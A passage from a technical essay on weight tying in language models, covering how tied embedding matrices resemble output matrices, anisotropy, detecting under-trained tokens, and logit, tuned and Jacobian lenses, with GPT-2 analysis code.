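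The untied figures are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no baseline for them. A lens that always gave the model's average prediction would have a divergence equal to the entropy of that average minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If these were, say, 10.5 and 3.5 bits, which are plausible values, the divergence would be 7 bits, the same as for the Pythia-2.8B and untied OLMo lenses. Those lenses may therefore have learned little more than which tokens are common.

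The two OLMo models are the most closely matched pair and have the smallest gap, and their figures are below the uniform limit. They provide the best evidence for a disadvantage of tying, although their different training data could also affect the gap. Chang and Bergen's results for the smaller models suggest the opposite, since their linear map recovered bigrams much better from the retrained GPT-2 small, which is probably tied, than from Pythia 160M.

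The figures at the input also don't measure how well the first layer works, because they describe the embedding before any layer has acted on it. The change in divergence from the input to the first layer's output would be more relevant, but only once the lenses have converged. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the higher divergence may not be a meaningful drawback, since later layers may compensate for it.

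### Isolating the effect of tying

To isolate the effect of tying on the early layers, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the same data in the same order, with several random seeds for each design. Models the size of Pythia 160M would be small enough to make this practical. The experiment should include an untied version, a tied version, and a tied version with one trained d by d matrix between the final normalisation and the unembedding.

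The third version removes the symmetry and repetition limits but keeps a single embedding matrix. At a width of 768, it adds about 0.6 million parameters, compared with 38.6 million for a separate unembedding. If its first MLP behaves like the untied version's, the limits on the direct path caused the difference. If it behaves like the tied version's, the more likely causes are the shared weights and the smaller parameter count. A fourth version with a larger first MLP and as many parameters as the untied version would help distinguish between those two causes.

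For each model, the researchers would compute the self-ranking rate and the agreement with bigram counts before and after each block. They would train the tuned lenses from more than one starting point until the loss stopped falling. They should train every lens to match the same bigram probabilities as well as its own model's output, because the models' outputs differ in confidence.

An experiment that takes less compute starts from a trained tied model, copies the shared matrix for the input and changes only the copy. In a crude, informal version on GPT-2 small, setting the token embeddings to zero in the 30 or so coordinates that carry the most information about position slightly lowered the loss, as long as the unembedding kept its values. Ordinary training could not have made this change, because any update to the shared matrix changes both the embedding and the unembedding.

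The next step would be to train the input copy while freezing everything else. If the same extra training on an untied model's input matrix reduced loss by less, the tied model's fall in loss would measure how much sharing the matrix had impaired the layers that read from it. This would underestimate the full effect, because the frozen layers have already adapted to the shared matrix.

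## Judging what a shared matrix has learned

Researchers often examine an embedding matrix by listing the tokens with the vectors closest to a given token's. Two tokens can be close because they have similar meanings, because the model predicts them in similar places, or because they are about equally common. In an untied model, W_E and W_U can group tokens differently, and comparing them helps separate the first explanation from the second. The evidence so far suggests that a tied matrix mostly groups tokens as an output matrix would.

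### What each matrix should group together

Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, define two kinds of similarity. Tokens a and b are semantically equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the probability of any other token y:

P(y | context, a) = P(y | context, b)

They are conditionally equivalent if they are equally likely to appear in every context:

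P(a | context) = P(b | context)

"Semantic" has an unusual sense here, in which opposites can count as nearly equivalent. Replacing "empty" with "full" in "the glass of water is half empty" hardly changes how likely "glass" is. In a model that predicts only the next token, semantic equivalence depends on the text after a token, and conditional equivalence depends on the text before it.

Two tokens can be similar as inputs but not as outputs, or similar as outputs but not as inputs. Much the same words follow " The" and " the", so W_E should place them close together. But " The" usually starts a sentence and " the" usually doesn't, so W_U should keep them apart. The reverse is true of " a" and " an", which appear in similar places but precede different words.

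The linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 distributional hypothesis holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Bertolotti and Cazzola formalise it as the claim that equivalence in meaning and equivalence in context coincide. If this is true, the input and output matrices need the same groupings, so one matrix can serve as both without loss. Otherwise, some tokens need vectors that are close together in one matrix and far apart in the other, which a shared matrix can't provide.

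The output half of this argument has a simple proof. If a perfect model always gives a and b the same probability, their logits are equal for every final vector h, so

h · (u_a − u_b) = 0

where u_a and u_b are the two unembedding columns. If the final vectors span all d dimensions, this is possible only when u_a = u_b.

The argument about input embeddings is weaker. For a model with one attention layer, Bertolotti and Cazzola prove that the embeddings of semantically equivalent tokens differ by at most twice the norm of a matrix that contains all the embeddings in the context, including the token's own. This bound also holds for unrelated tokens, because any two vectors differ by at most twice the length of the longer one, and a row's length can't exceed the norm of the matrix that contains it. A model could also give two equivalent tokens different embeddings and have its layers ignore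 the difference. The claim that W_E groups tokens by meaning therefore rests on experiments.

### A test with two spellings of each digit

Bertolotti and Cazzola tested the argument on strings of seven binary digits. One digit is hidden, and a final letter indicates whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so the model can work out the missing digit. Each digit has two interchangeable spellings. The strings spell 1 as 1A or 1B equally often, but they spell 0 as 0A 10 per cent of the time and as 0B the other 90 per cent. The researchers used a one-layer transformer with a width of 4 and trained each version five times.

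In the untied model, the input embeddings of 0A and 0B converged, as did those of 1A and 1B, but in the output matrix only 1A and 1B converged. In the tied model, 1A and 1B converged faster than in the untied one, but the distance between 0A and 0B was unstable, and accuracy was slightly lower. The tied model did slightly better when only the 1s had two spellings, while the untied model did much better when only the 0s had two.

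The difference between 0A and 0B is one of frequency, though, not of context. Both appear in exactly the same places, always in a ratio of one to nine. A perfect model needs

h · (u_0B − u_0A) = log 9

or about 2.2, for every final vector h. A separate bias for each token could supply this difference and leave the two columns identical, but Bertolotti and Cazzola assume an output layer without one. They note that a looser definition could require only that the two probabilities be proportional, and under that definition the distributional hypothesis would hold for both pairs. What the experiment shows, then, is that an output matrix without a bias has to separate tokens by frequency, even when they have the same meaning and occur in the same contexts. This is useful to know, because many current language models have no output bias.

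In a model with two layers and a width of 32, tying no longer affected accuracy, but 0A and 0B still came close together only in the untied input matrix. A tied model can therefore perform as well as an untied one even when the distances between its embeddings are a worse guide to meaning.

In a test on natural text, Bertolotti and Cazzola gave 100 common tokens in a collection of books two randomly chosen spellings each, with equal probability. The spellings of each token moved together in the tied matrix and in both untied ones. Since the design made the two kinds of equivalence agree for these pairs, the test couldn't show what happens when they conflict. Bertolotti and Cazzola also concede that measuring how far the hypothesis holds for a real dataset may be infeasible.

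### Which untied matrix a tied one resembles

A more direct approach is to compare a trained tied matrix with the input and output matrices of a similar untied model. Lopardo and colleagues did this for the three pairs of models described earlier. Separately trained models use unrelated coordinates, and without adjustment the average cosine between a token's vectors in two of these matrices is close to zero. So they fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other by least squares, then averaged the cosine between each token's mapped vector and its vector in the other matrix.

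They also found each token's ten nearest neighbours in each matrix and measured the share that the two lists had in common. This comparison needs no map, and it is the only one available for the Qwen3 pair.

| Matrices compared | OLMo-1B, cosine | OLMo-1B, neighbours | Qwen3, neighbours | GPT-Neo and Pythia, cosine | GPT-Neo and Pythia, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied input and untied output | 0.574 | 0.455 | 0.366 | 0.518 | 0.611 |
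| Untied output and tied | 0.719 | 0.733 | 0.710 | 0.637 | 0.408 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.525 | 0.496 | 0.366 | 0.507 | 0.372 |

The paper gives no baseline for its cosines, but they need one because a linear map has d² free entries and can partly fit even two random matrices. The expected cosine for random matrices is about √(d/V), where d is the embedding width and V is the number of tokens compared. That is 0.20 for OLMo-1B and 0.26 for GPT-Neo and Pythia, where the comparison covers about 37,000 matched tokens. For the neighbour lists, chance overlap is close to zero.

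The tied OLMo matrix shares 73 per cent of its neighbours with the output matrix of the untied OLMo model, which was trained on a different version of the data. The untied model's own input and output matrices share only 46 per cent. In both OLMo and Qwen3, the tied matrix is at most slightly closer to the untied input matrix than the untied output matrix is. On these measures, the tied matrix looks like an output matrix that the model also uses for input.

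GPT-Neo and Pythia fit this pattern less well. Pythia's own input and output matrices share 61 per cent of their neighbours, far more than either shares with GPT-Neo's tied matrix. The tied matrix is still closer to Pythia's output matrix than to its input matrix, but only by 0.408 to 0.372. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that the larger differences between these two models weaken the effect. An offset like the one in the smaller GPT-Neo could also distort the tied matrix's neighbour lists. Separately trained matrices don't always group tokens very differently, as Pythia's 61 per cent overlap shows.

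None of these comparisons includes a second run of the untied model, which would show how closely two input matrices, or two output matrices, match when only the run differs. This matters because input matrices change slowly: after 20,000 training steps, the untied OLMo-1B's input embeddings had an average cosine of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for its output matrix. Random values left over from one run can't match anything in another, so an input matrix that keeps more of them will match every other matrix less well. This makes the size of the output bias uncertain, but it can't explain the whole result, since the finished untied input matrix matches its own model's output matrix at 0.574 and the tied matrix at only 0.525.

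### Does gradient size explain the bias?

The output layer affects every token at every step. For one position with final vector h, the gradient of the loss with respect to the unembedding column of token b is

(p_b − y_b) h

Here p_b is the predicted probability of b, and y_b is 1 if b is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Since p_b is never zero, every unembedding column gets some gradient from every position. An embedding row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the input, and that gradient must pass back through all the layers.

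Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients from the input and output sides separately for the first 1,000 steps. Measured by gradient length, the output side supplied about 70 per cent of the total for the matrix as a whole. For a token absent from a batch, the output side supplies the entire gradient for that token's row.

To test whether this imbalance causes the output bias, they trained a second tied model with the input gradients multiplied by five. They stopped both tied models after 10,000 steps and aligned their matrices with those of the untied model at the same step.

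| Tied model | Cosine with untied input | Cosine with untied output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.216 | 0.384 | 35.71 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 | 36.64 |

Both cosines moved slightly in the predicted direction. If the input gradients start with a 30 per cent share and the output gradients with 70, multiplying the input gradients by five should raise their share to about 68 per cent. Yet the matrix stayed much closer to the output side, and the gap between the two cosines shrank by only one eighth, from 0.168 to 0.147.

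The rise of 0.006 on the input side is especially hard to interpret, because each figure comes from a single run and nobody has measured how much the figures vary between runs. The untied input matrix was also still close to its random start, so the shared matrix had little to move towards. Lopardo and colleagues describe the alignment in this experiment as a Procrustes fit, which allows only rotations and reflections. Such a fit between two random matrices of OLMo-1B's size gives a cosine of about 0.17. At step 1,000, the ordinary tied model matched the untied input matrix at 0.172, which is no better than chance. Multiplying the input gradients by ten raised this match to 0.173 and lowered the match with the output matrix from 0.197 to 0.190.

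The fall on the output side is larger, but it has another possible explanation. The scaled model had slightly higher perplexity, and a model that has learned less would probably also have a less developed output matrix. Comparing the two models at equal loss rather than at an equal number of steps would help rule this out.

The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the balance of gradients can have a small influence on a tied matrix, not Lopardo and colleagues' conclusion that it is the main cause of the output bias. The output role may also constrain the matrix more than the input role does, because the first layer can learn to transform almost any set of distinct input vectors, whereas the logits depend directly on the output vectors. A tied matrix might then become output-like even if both gradients were the same size.

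### Length, shared offset and crowding

Even when you know which matrix a tied one resembles, its neighbour lists may reflect frequency more than meaning or use. This can happen because dot products favour long vectors, and a vector's length often depends on how common its token is. In the tied OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps, length rises with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then falls. In GPT-2, common tokens tend to have shorter vectors. Because the relationship differs between models, it helps to plot length against token counts before using dot products.

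Cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length, but token frequency can still affect it. An informal analysis of GPT-2 small's weights found that coordinate 138 also tracks how common a token is. The analysis also found that the next two main directions after the average embedding separate tokens with a leading space from those without one, so two tokens can look similar partly because both start a new word.

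A shared offset raises the cosine between all tokens at once. If every vector is the sum of a common part of length m and an unrelated individual part of length r, the average cosine between two tokens is about

m² / (m² + r²)

The large offset in GPT-Neo 125M has this effect, and subtracting the average vector removes it from the comparison.

The offset comes partly from the optimiser. The output gradients for all tokens at a position sum to zero, because the probabilities and the y_b both sum to 1. With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the average column of an untied W_U would therefore never change. Most language models use Adam, which divides each gradient entry by a running measure of that entry's size. Rare tokens have small gradients, so this division makes their steps much larger, and the updates no longer cancel. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk,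 2025) attributes the problem to this scaling and proposes a version of Adam that scales every token's gradients equally.

Crowding, or anisotropy, is the more general pattern, in which most vectors point into a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly over all directions. Gao and colleagues described it in 2019 in models with tied embeddings and called it the representation degeneration problem. They argued that the loss keeps pushing rare tokens away from the final vectors, and so in roughly the same direction.

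An untied W_E receives no such push, so untying should reduce crowding in the input embeddings if the push is the only cause. Machina and Mercer reported in 2024 that the representations of Pythia, which is untied, are less anisotropic than those of tied models, but Pythia differs from those models in other ways. Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, also found crowding in models whose training objectives should avoid the rare-token effect, including models of data other than text. Their results concern hidden states, so they don't rule out a separate effect of tying on the embedding matrix.

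Crowding isn't necessarily a defect either. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points to work showing that some earlier conclusions depended on fragile measures, and that evenly spread vectors can be incompatible with clear clusters. For reading neighbour lists, the practical concern is whether the list survives a change in how you compute it. This code compares three versions for one token in GPT-2:

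```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).float().requires_grad_(False)
W = model.get_input_embeddings().weight[:len(tok)]

def unit(X):
    return X / X.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)

a = tok.encode(" Monday")[0]
C = W - W.mean(0)                      # removes the shared offset
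scores = {"dot product": W @ W[a],
          "cosine": unit(W) @ unit(W)[a],
          "centred cosine": unit(C) @ unit(C)[a]}
for label, s in scores.items():
    print(label, tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(s.topk(11).indices.tolist()))

# Average cosine over all pairs, before and after centring
print(unit(W).mean(0).norm() ** 2, unit(C).mean(0).norm() ** 2)
```

If the dot-product list differs from the cosine list, length is affecting the result. If centring changes the list again, the offset is affecting it too. If a few directions still hold most of the variation after centring, you can remove them one at a time and see which neighbours remain, though those directions may also contain real information.

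Separating meaning, use and frequency requires counts from text. For a sample of token pairs, these counts show how similar the distributions of following tokens are, how similar the distributions of preceding tokens are, and how far apart the log frequencies are. A regression can then predict the centred cosine from all three measures. A large coefficient for following tokens suggests input-like grouping, and a large one for preceding tokens suggests output-like grouping. Adjacent tokens are only a rough stand-in for whole contexts, and the first two measures will be correlated wherever the distributional hypothesis holds. Pairs such as " The" and " the", or " a" and " an", are the most useful because those two measures differ for them.

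### Finding under-trained tokens

Tokenizer designers often build the vocabulary from different text than the model trains on, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. A prompt that contains one can produce strange output. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in the GPT-2 vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searches for such tokens in the model's weights, using a method that depends on whether the input and output embeddings are tied.

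In an untied model, researchers look for short rows of W_E. If a token never appears in the input, its row receives no gradient, so only weight decay can change it. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, for example, the row would shrink to about 5 per cent of its starting length after 100,000 steps.

Unused rows differ between models because developers apply weight decay differently. In OLMo v1.7, these rows are close to zero. In Pythia, weight decay applies only to weights that the model uses in a given step, so unused rows keep a low but non-zero length that still distinguishes them. The first OLMo applied no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output matrix instead.

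In a tied model, the loss updates every row of the shared matrix, including those of unused tokens. An unused token is never the correct answer, so y_b is always 0 and each position moves the token's vector by a small multiple of −p_b h. The final vector h at a given position is the same for all tokens, so the vectors of all unused tokens move in nearly the same direction, away from the typical final vector. They end up close to one another rather than to their starting values.

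Land and Bartolo use this shared direction to find them. They average the vectors of some tokens that they know to be unused, then rank the rest of the vocabulary by cosine distance from that average. Good reference tokens include the byte values F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8 text. With the variables from the code above, the search in GPT-2 is

```python
n = int(0.02 * len(W))                 # the top 2 per cent, as in the paper
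ref = tok.convert_tokens_to_ids([chr(b) for b in range(0xF5, 0x100)])
centre = unit(W[ref].mean(0, keepdim=True))
candidates = (unit(W) @ centre[0]).topk(n).indices

# For an untied model such as Pythia, use the shortest input rows instead:
# candidates = W.norm(dim=1).topk(n, largest=False).indices
```

The ranking only produces candidates. Land and Bartolo drop tokens that are incomplete characters or that the tokenizer can never produce, then prompt the model to repeat each remaining one. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 per cent in all three of their prompts. Running this check on all 49,575 tokens in OLMo v1.7 found 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were among the 993 top candidates.

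The offset that distorts neighbour lists has little effect here. Gemma's tied rows are very similar, yet centring them raised the number of confirmed tokens only from 3,161 to 3,310 in the 2-billion-parameter version and from 800 to 802 in the 7-billion one. Centring made no difference in GPT-2 Medium. Where both indicators are available, they also give similar counts, such as 177 for the output direction and 175 for input length in OLMo v1.7.

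The number of under-trained tokens in a model is weak evidence about the effect of tying. Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 such tokens in Pythia and 178 in OLMo v1.7, although both models are untied and use nearly the same tokenizer. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from the Pile, which Pythia was also trained on but OLMo was not.

In an untied model, one can also identify tokens that appear only as input, such as a start-of-text marker. The marker's input row is trained normally, but its output column lies among those of the unused tokens. In a tied model, input and output training both affect the same vector, so the search can miss such a token or flag it wrongly.

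Several of the odd tokens that GPT-2's direct path returned earlier are probably under-trained. Land and Bartolo confirmed that "InstoreAndOnline", a fragment of one of them, is under-trained in both GPT-2 models they tested. In a tied matrix, the nearest neighbours of an under-trained token are likely to be other tokens that rarely or never appeared in training, whatever their meanings. It is best to remove these tokens before drawing conclusions from a neighbour list or clustering the vocabulary.

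## Reading hidden states as tokens

Researchers also turn hidden states into token lists. A hidden state is the residual stream at one position after a given layer. In a tied model, reading a state with the input embeddings gives the same result as reading it with the output embeddings, so a high score for " Obama" may mean that the token at this position is " Obama" or that " Obama" comes next.

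To see where the ambiguity comes from, write the state at a position with input token a as h_ℓ = e_a + r_ℓ, where r_ℓ is the position vector, if there is one, plus everything the layers have added. Without the final normalisation, the tied score for token b is

h_ℓ · e_b = e_a · e_b + r_ℓ · e_b

When b is the input token in a tied model, the first term is the squared length of its embedding, which is positive regardless of what the layers compute. In an untied model, that term is e_a · u_a, which is close to zero for most tokens if the two matrices are nearly orthogonal. If the logit lens returns the input token in an untied model, it is more likely that some layer has added that token's output direction to the hidden state, for instance because the model predicts a repeat.

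### GPT-2 layer by layer

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a blog post about the largest GPT-2, introduced the logit lens. That model has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The post's version of the lens normalises each state but leaves out the learned scale and bias, so its rankings can differ from those of the full formula.

At the embedding, the lens gives nearly all the probability to the input token. After the first layer, the input token is usually no longer ranked first, and it rarely returns to the top. The top guesses in the next few layers are sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes words of roughly the right kind. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and a later one was the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continues with "billion". By the middle layers, the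 model's final top prediction is usually already ranked near the top, and the remaining layers mostly reorder the leading candidates.

To measure the change, nostalgebraist computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's final distribution to each layer's. The divergence was well above 30 at the embedding, fell abruptly after the first layer and then declined smoothly. At first, nostalgebraist thought this meant that the first layer moves the state from input space into output space.

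The size of the fall in divergence doesn't support that conclusion. A uniform distribution would have a divergence of at most 15.6 bits, or 10.8 nats. The embedding's divergence is so high because the lens assigns a high probability to the wrong token, and spreading that probability out is enough to produce most of the fall. A uniform distribution would also count as closer to the output than to the input, because the model's final distribution is more spread out than one that puts all its probability on a single token. The sensible early guesses are better evidence of prediction, but they don't appear at every position.

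After readers commented, nostalgebraist added the same measurement relative to the input, and the jump after the first layer was far smaller. The input token often stayed ranked in the hundreds or thousands, well above the middle of the vocabulary. How well it kept its rank depended on context, since the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed in very different ways.

One of nostalgebraist's test texts used the phrase "when people say plasma" in two successive sentences and broke off at the second "plasma". At the first "plasma", the token kept an unusually high rank through the layers. A comma comes next, so the high rank probably reflects the input. At the second "say", the model correctly predicted "plasma", but the token reached the top only in the last few layers. The input there is "say", so the score for "plasma" must reflect the prediction. A high rank for the same token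 in the same model can therefore reflect either the input or the prediction, and only the surrounding text shows which.

### Where the lens fails

GPT-2 turned out to be a favourable case. Belrose and colleagues report failures in three other model families:

| Model | What the logit lens returns | Tied or untied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Few plausible predictions until late layers | Tied |
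| BLOOM 560M | Often the input token, in more than half the layers | Tied, from its parameter count |
| OPT-125M | Often the input token, in more than half the layers | Tied, from its parameter count |

BLOOM is a multilingual model with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. At a width of 1,024, separate input and output embedding matrices would hold about 514 million parameters, leaving far too few for the 24 layers of a 560-million-parameter model. Meta's OPT-125M has layers and a vocabulary about the size of the smallest GPT-2's, and a separate output matrix would bring it to about 164 million parameters.

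In BLOOM and OPT, the input token was seldom a plausible continuation, so the lens was probably reflecting the embedding rather than a prediction. Tying makes this possible but not inevitable, since GPT-2 is also tied and its input token is no longer ranked first after one layer. The difference may depend on how large the early layers' additions are compared with the embedding, and whether they cancel it.

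The lens fails in another way on GPT-Neo. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with the model's last layer kept in place. Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias by averaging its probabilities over a large body of text and comparing that average with the model's own. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. A biased lens favours the same tokens whatever the context. GPT-Neo 125M has a large offset in its embeddings, and a similar offset in the 2.7-billion-parameter model would have this effect, but no one seems to have tested this.

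Untying the embeddings removes one source of ambiguity but doesn't make early layers readable. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 makes two coordinates so large that they dominate the variation in the hidden states. Even with those removed, the states' covariance drifts steadily from layer to layer, so a matrix trained to read the last layer fits the early ones poorly.

### Transpose and pseudo-inverse

A tied model scores tokens by multiplying a hidden state by W_E^T, the transpose of the embedding matrix. W_E^T is therefore the right matrix for finding the next token, but it may not be right for finding the input token, because the transpose doesn't undo the embedding.

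The d by d product W_U W_E can be the identity, unlike the V by V product W_E W_U. If it were, scoring a vector against every token and then summing the token embeddings weighted by those scores would return the original vector. In a tied model this product is W_E^T W_E, whose entries are the dot products between columns of W_E, so it is the identity only if the columns are orthogonal to each other and each has length 1. *Rethinking Weight Tying* points out that nothing in ordinary training enforces this.

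The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse corrects for the overlap. If the columns of W_E are linearly independent, it is

W_E^+ = (W_E^T W_E)^−1 W_E^T

The scores h W_E^+ are the smallest set of token weights, measured by their sum of squares, that rebuilds h from the embeddings.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of 2, and let the hidden state be the embedding of A, which is (2, 1):

| Token | Embedding | Transpose score | Pseudo-inverse score |
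|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.67 |
| B | (3, 3) | 9 | 0.33 |
| C | (1, 2) | 4 | −0.33 |

The transpose ranks B first, while the pseudo-inverse recovers A. The columns of W_E, (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), are correlated, so W_E^T W_E has 14 on its diagonal and 13 off it. The embeddings' squared components along the direction (1, 1) add up to 27, compared with 1 along (1, −1). The transpose therefore scores B highest, because B has the largest component along (1, 1). The pseudo-inverse divides the component along each direction by that direction's total, so the small difference between the two coordinates also affects the ranking. It recovers B and C correctly too.

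When there are more tokens than dimensions, the pseudo-inverse doesn't always rank the correct token first. For example, if the width is 1 and two tokens have embeddings 1 and 2, it ranks the second token first for both inputs. It can also magnify noise in directions where the embeddings vary little. It isn't a better logit lens either, because if (2, 1) were the final state after normalisation, the model would give B the highest logit.

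The pseudo-inverse works best on a state that still consists mainly of embeddings, but GPT-2's states no longer do after the first layer. For later layers, a commenter on *interpreting GPT* suggested training a linear model to reconstruct the input from the hidden state, either one per layer or one for all layers. If this works on tokens held out from training, the input is still recoverable even where its logit-lens rank is low. Success would not show that later layers use the information.

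On the output side, the pseudo-inverse gives a vector for changing a prediction. *Rethinking Weight Tying* represents each output token by its row of W_U^+. In the example, A's row is (0.56, −0.44). Adding it to the final state changes the three logits by 0.67, 0.33 and −0.33, so A's logit rises most. Adding A's embedding instead would raise B's logit most. A token's column of W_U is the vector for reading its score, but its row of W_U^+ can be a better choice for raising that score without raising others.

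### Separating the two readings

The most direct control is to subtract the embedding's own contribution from the lens scores. The subtraction should keep the divisor of the full state, since recomputing it would rescale everything else. This code prints the ranks of the input token and of the model's final prediction at each layer of GPT-2, before and after the subtraction:

```python
import torch
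from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).eval().requires_grad_(False)
ln, W = model.transformer.ln_f, model.transformer.wte.weight

ids = tok("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", return_tensors="pt").input_ids
out = model(ids, output_hidden_states=True)
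a = ids[0, -1]                      # input token at the last position
b = out.logits[0, -1].argmax()      # the model's own prediction
e = W[a] - W[a].mean()

def rank(scores, token):
    return int((scores > scores[token]).sum()) + 1

# The last hidden state is left out: the library has already normalised it
for layer, h in enumerate(out.hidden_states[:-1]):
    h = h[0, -1]
    divisor = (h.var(unbiased=False) + ln.eps).sqrt()
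    full = ln(h) @ W.T
    rest = full - (e / divisor * ln.weight) @ W.T
    print(layer, rank(full, a), rank(full, b), rank(rest, a), rank(rest, b))
```

If the input token ranks high only before the subtraction, the original embedding accounts for its score. If it still ranks high afterwards, a layer has written something similar to that embedding, which could be a copy of the input or a prediction that the token will repeat. A very low rank after the subtraction suggests that the layers had already cancelled the embedding by writing its opposite, so the subtraction removed it a second time.

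A well-chosen prompt can distinguish the two readings without changing the model. In the code, the input token is " of" and a sensible next token is the name of a city, so the two are hard to confuse. A better test uses a pair of prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", which end in the same token but have different continuations. A score that reflects the input should stay about the same between them, while one that reflects the prediction should change. The reverse test keeps the expected next token and changes the last input token. Repetitive text such as "ha ha ha" can't distinguish the readings because both give the same token.

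Comparing the logit lens with a tuned lens can also help, because training should make the tuned lens discard a leftover embedding that doesn't help prediction. If the input token ranks first in the logit lens but not in the tuned lens, a leftover embedding is the likely reason. But Chang and Bergen warn that the tuned lens may also make bigram predictions of its own. A tuned lens trained on the embeddings alone provides a baseline for these predictions. The comparison also requires that the tuned lens's training has converged, which is doubtful for the tied models whose early-layer divergences Lopardo and colleagues report.

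None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the direction in question. That takes an intervention, in which you change the hidden state and let the remaining layers run. In a tied model, the obvious version of this test is misleading. If you add αe_b to a state, the residual stream carries it to the end, and, leaving out the final gain and mean subtraction, it adds

α |e_b|² / σ

to the logit of b, where σ is the final divisor. The logit rises even if no later layer reads the vector. You can subtract this automatic part from the measured change, but it's more informative to look at the other tokens. If the model treats the added vector as the input "Barack", the score of "Obama" should rise. If it treats it as a prediction of "Barack", the main effect should be on "Barack" itself.

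Belrose and colleagues used interventions to test whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. They removed a direction by replacing each state's component along it with the average over the dataset, because setting the component to zero can put the state outside the range the model normally handles. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered greatly to the lens but little to the model.

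"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether changing a hidden state affects a lens's prediction and the model's output in the same way. The test replaces the values along the state's ten most important directions with values from another text. In Pythia 160M, the two changes matched better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Pythia's embeddings are untied, though, so these results don't show how either lens handles the input embedding left in a tied model's hidden states.

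### The Jacobian lens

A more recent method defines a token's direction by its effect on what the model goes on to write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. They take the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to a hidden state, which describes how a small change in the state would alter the final vectors at the same position and at later ones. They average this derivative over positions and a thousand prompts to get one d by d matrix J_ℓ for each layer. With vectors as rows, the lens is

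JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(Norm(h_ℓ J_ℓ) W_U)

Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens. The tuned lens also places a matrix in front of W_U, but fits that matrix to the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that on problems with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step. They consider the logit lens more useful for seeing such steps, though less reliable than the Jacobian lens in early layers.

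The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens readings were mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. In most of the remaining layers they were words for concepts the model was working with, and in the last few they were the next token. For example, when the model copied a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits, "orange" was the top reading at several layers in the middle of the word "crookedly". In later layers, the top reading was the word's next fragment.

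The method interprets hidden states only by their effect on the output, and never compares them with rows of W_E. It assumes that a direction represents a token if it tends to make the model produce that token now or later. The ambiguity remains in a tied model, where a leftover input embedding can still raise its own token's score. This happens because the residual stream adds every layer's output to its input, so the derivative at the same position always includes an identity term. The method also averages over later positions, whose derivatives have no identity term, so the size of this effect has to be measured. Claude's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether its embeddings are tied, but the method also works on open models.

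Even without a leftover embedding, the lens can return the input token. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country name's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They then applied the lens to the hidden state at the country's position. When the input was clearly one country, its name began to appear in the lens after a few layers. The name was already in the input, so its appearance can't be taken as a prediction of the next token. It may reflect the input, or a concept the model could mention later.

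Their interventions show that the same token's direction can serve different functions at different depths. They gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, then asked it to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's direction in late layers made the model less likely to say the word in both tasks. Removing it about 40 to 50 per cent of the way through the model barely affected naming the concept, but when asked for something else, the model said the concept's word about five times as often. A test of only whether the word became less likely would have missed this effect. At that earlier depth, the model seems to use the direction to keep track of the concept rather than to say it.

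Gurnee and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse to exchange one concept for another. They put the lens vectors of the two tokens in a matrix and find the coordinates that best rebuild the state from them. They then swap the two coordinates and leave the rest of the state unchanged. Dot products would not work as coordinates, as the three-token example shows. The state (2, 1) is exactly A, but its dot products with A and B are 5 and 9. Its pseudo-inverse coordinates are 1 and 0, and swapping them turns A into B. In Claude, such swaps brought the new concept into the top five outputs in 88 per cent of trials in which the model had to think of an item from a category and name it.

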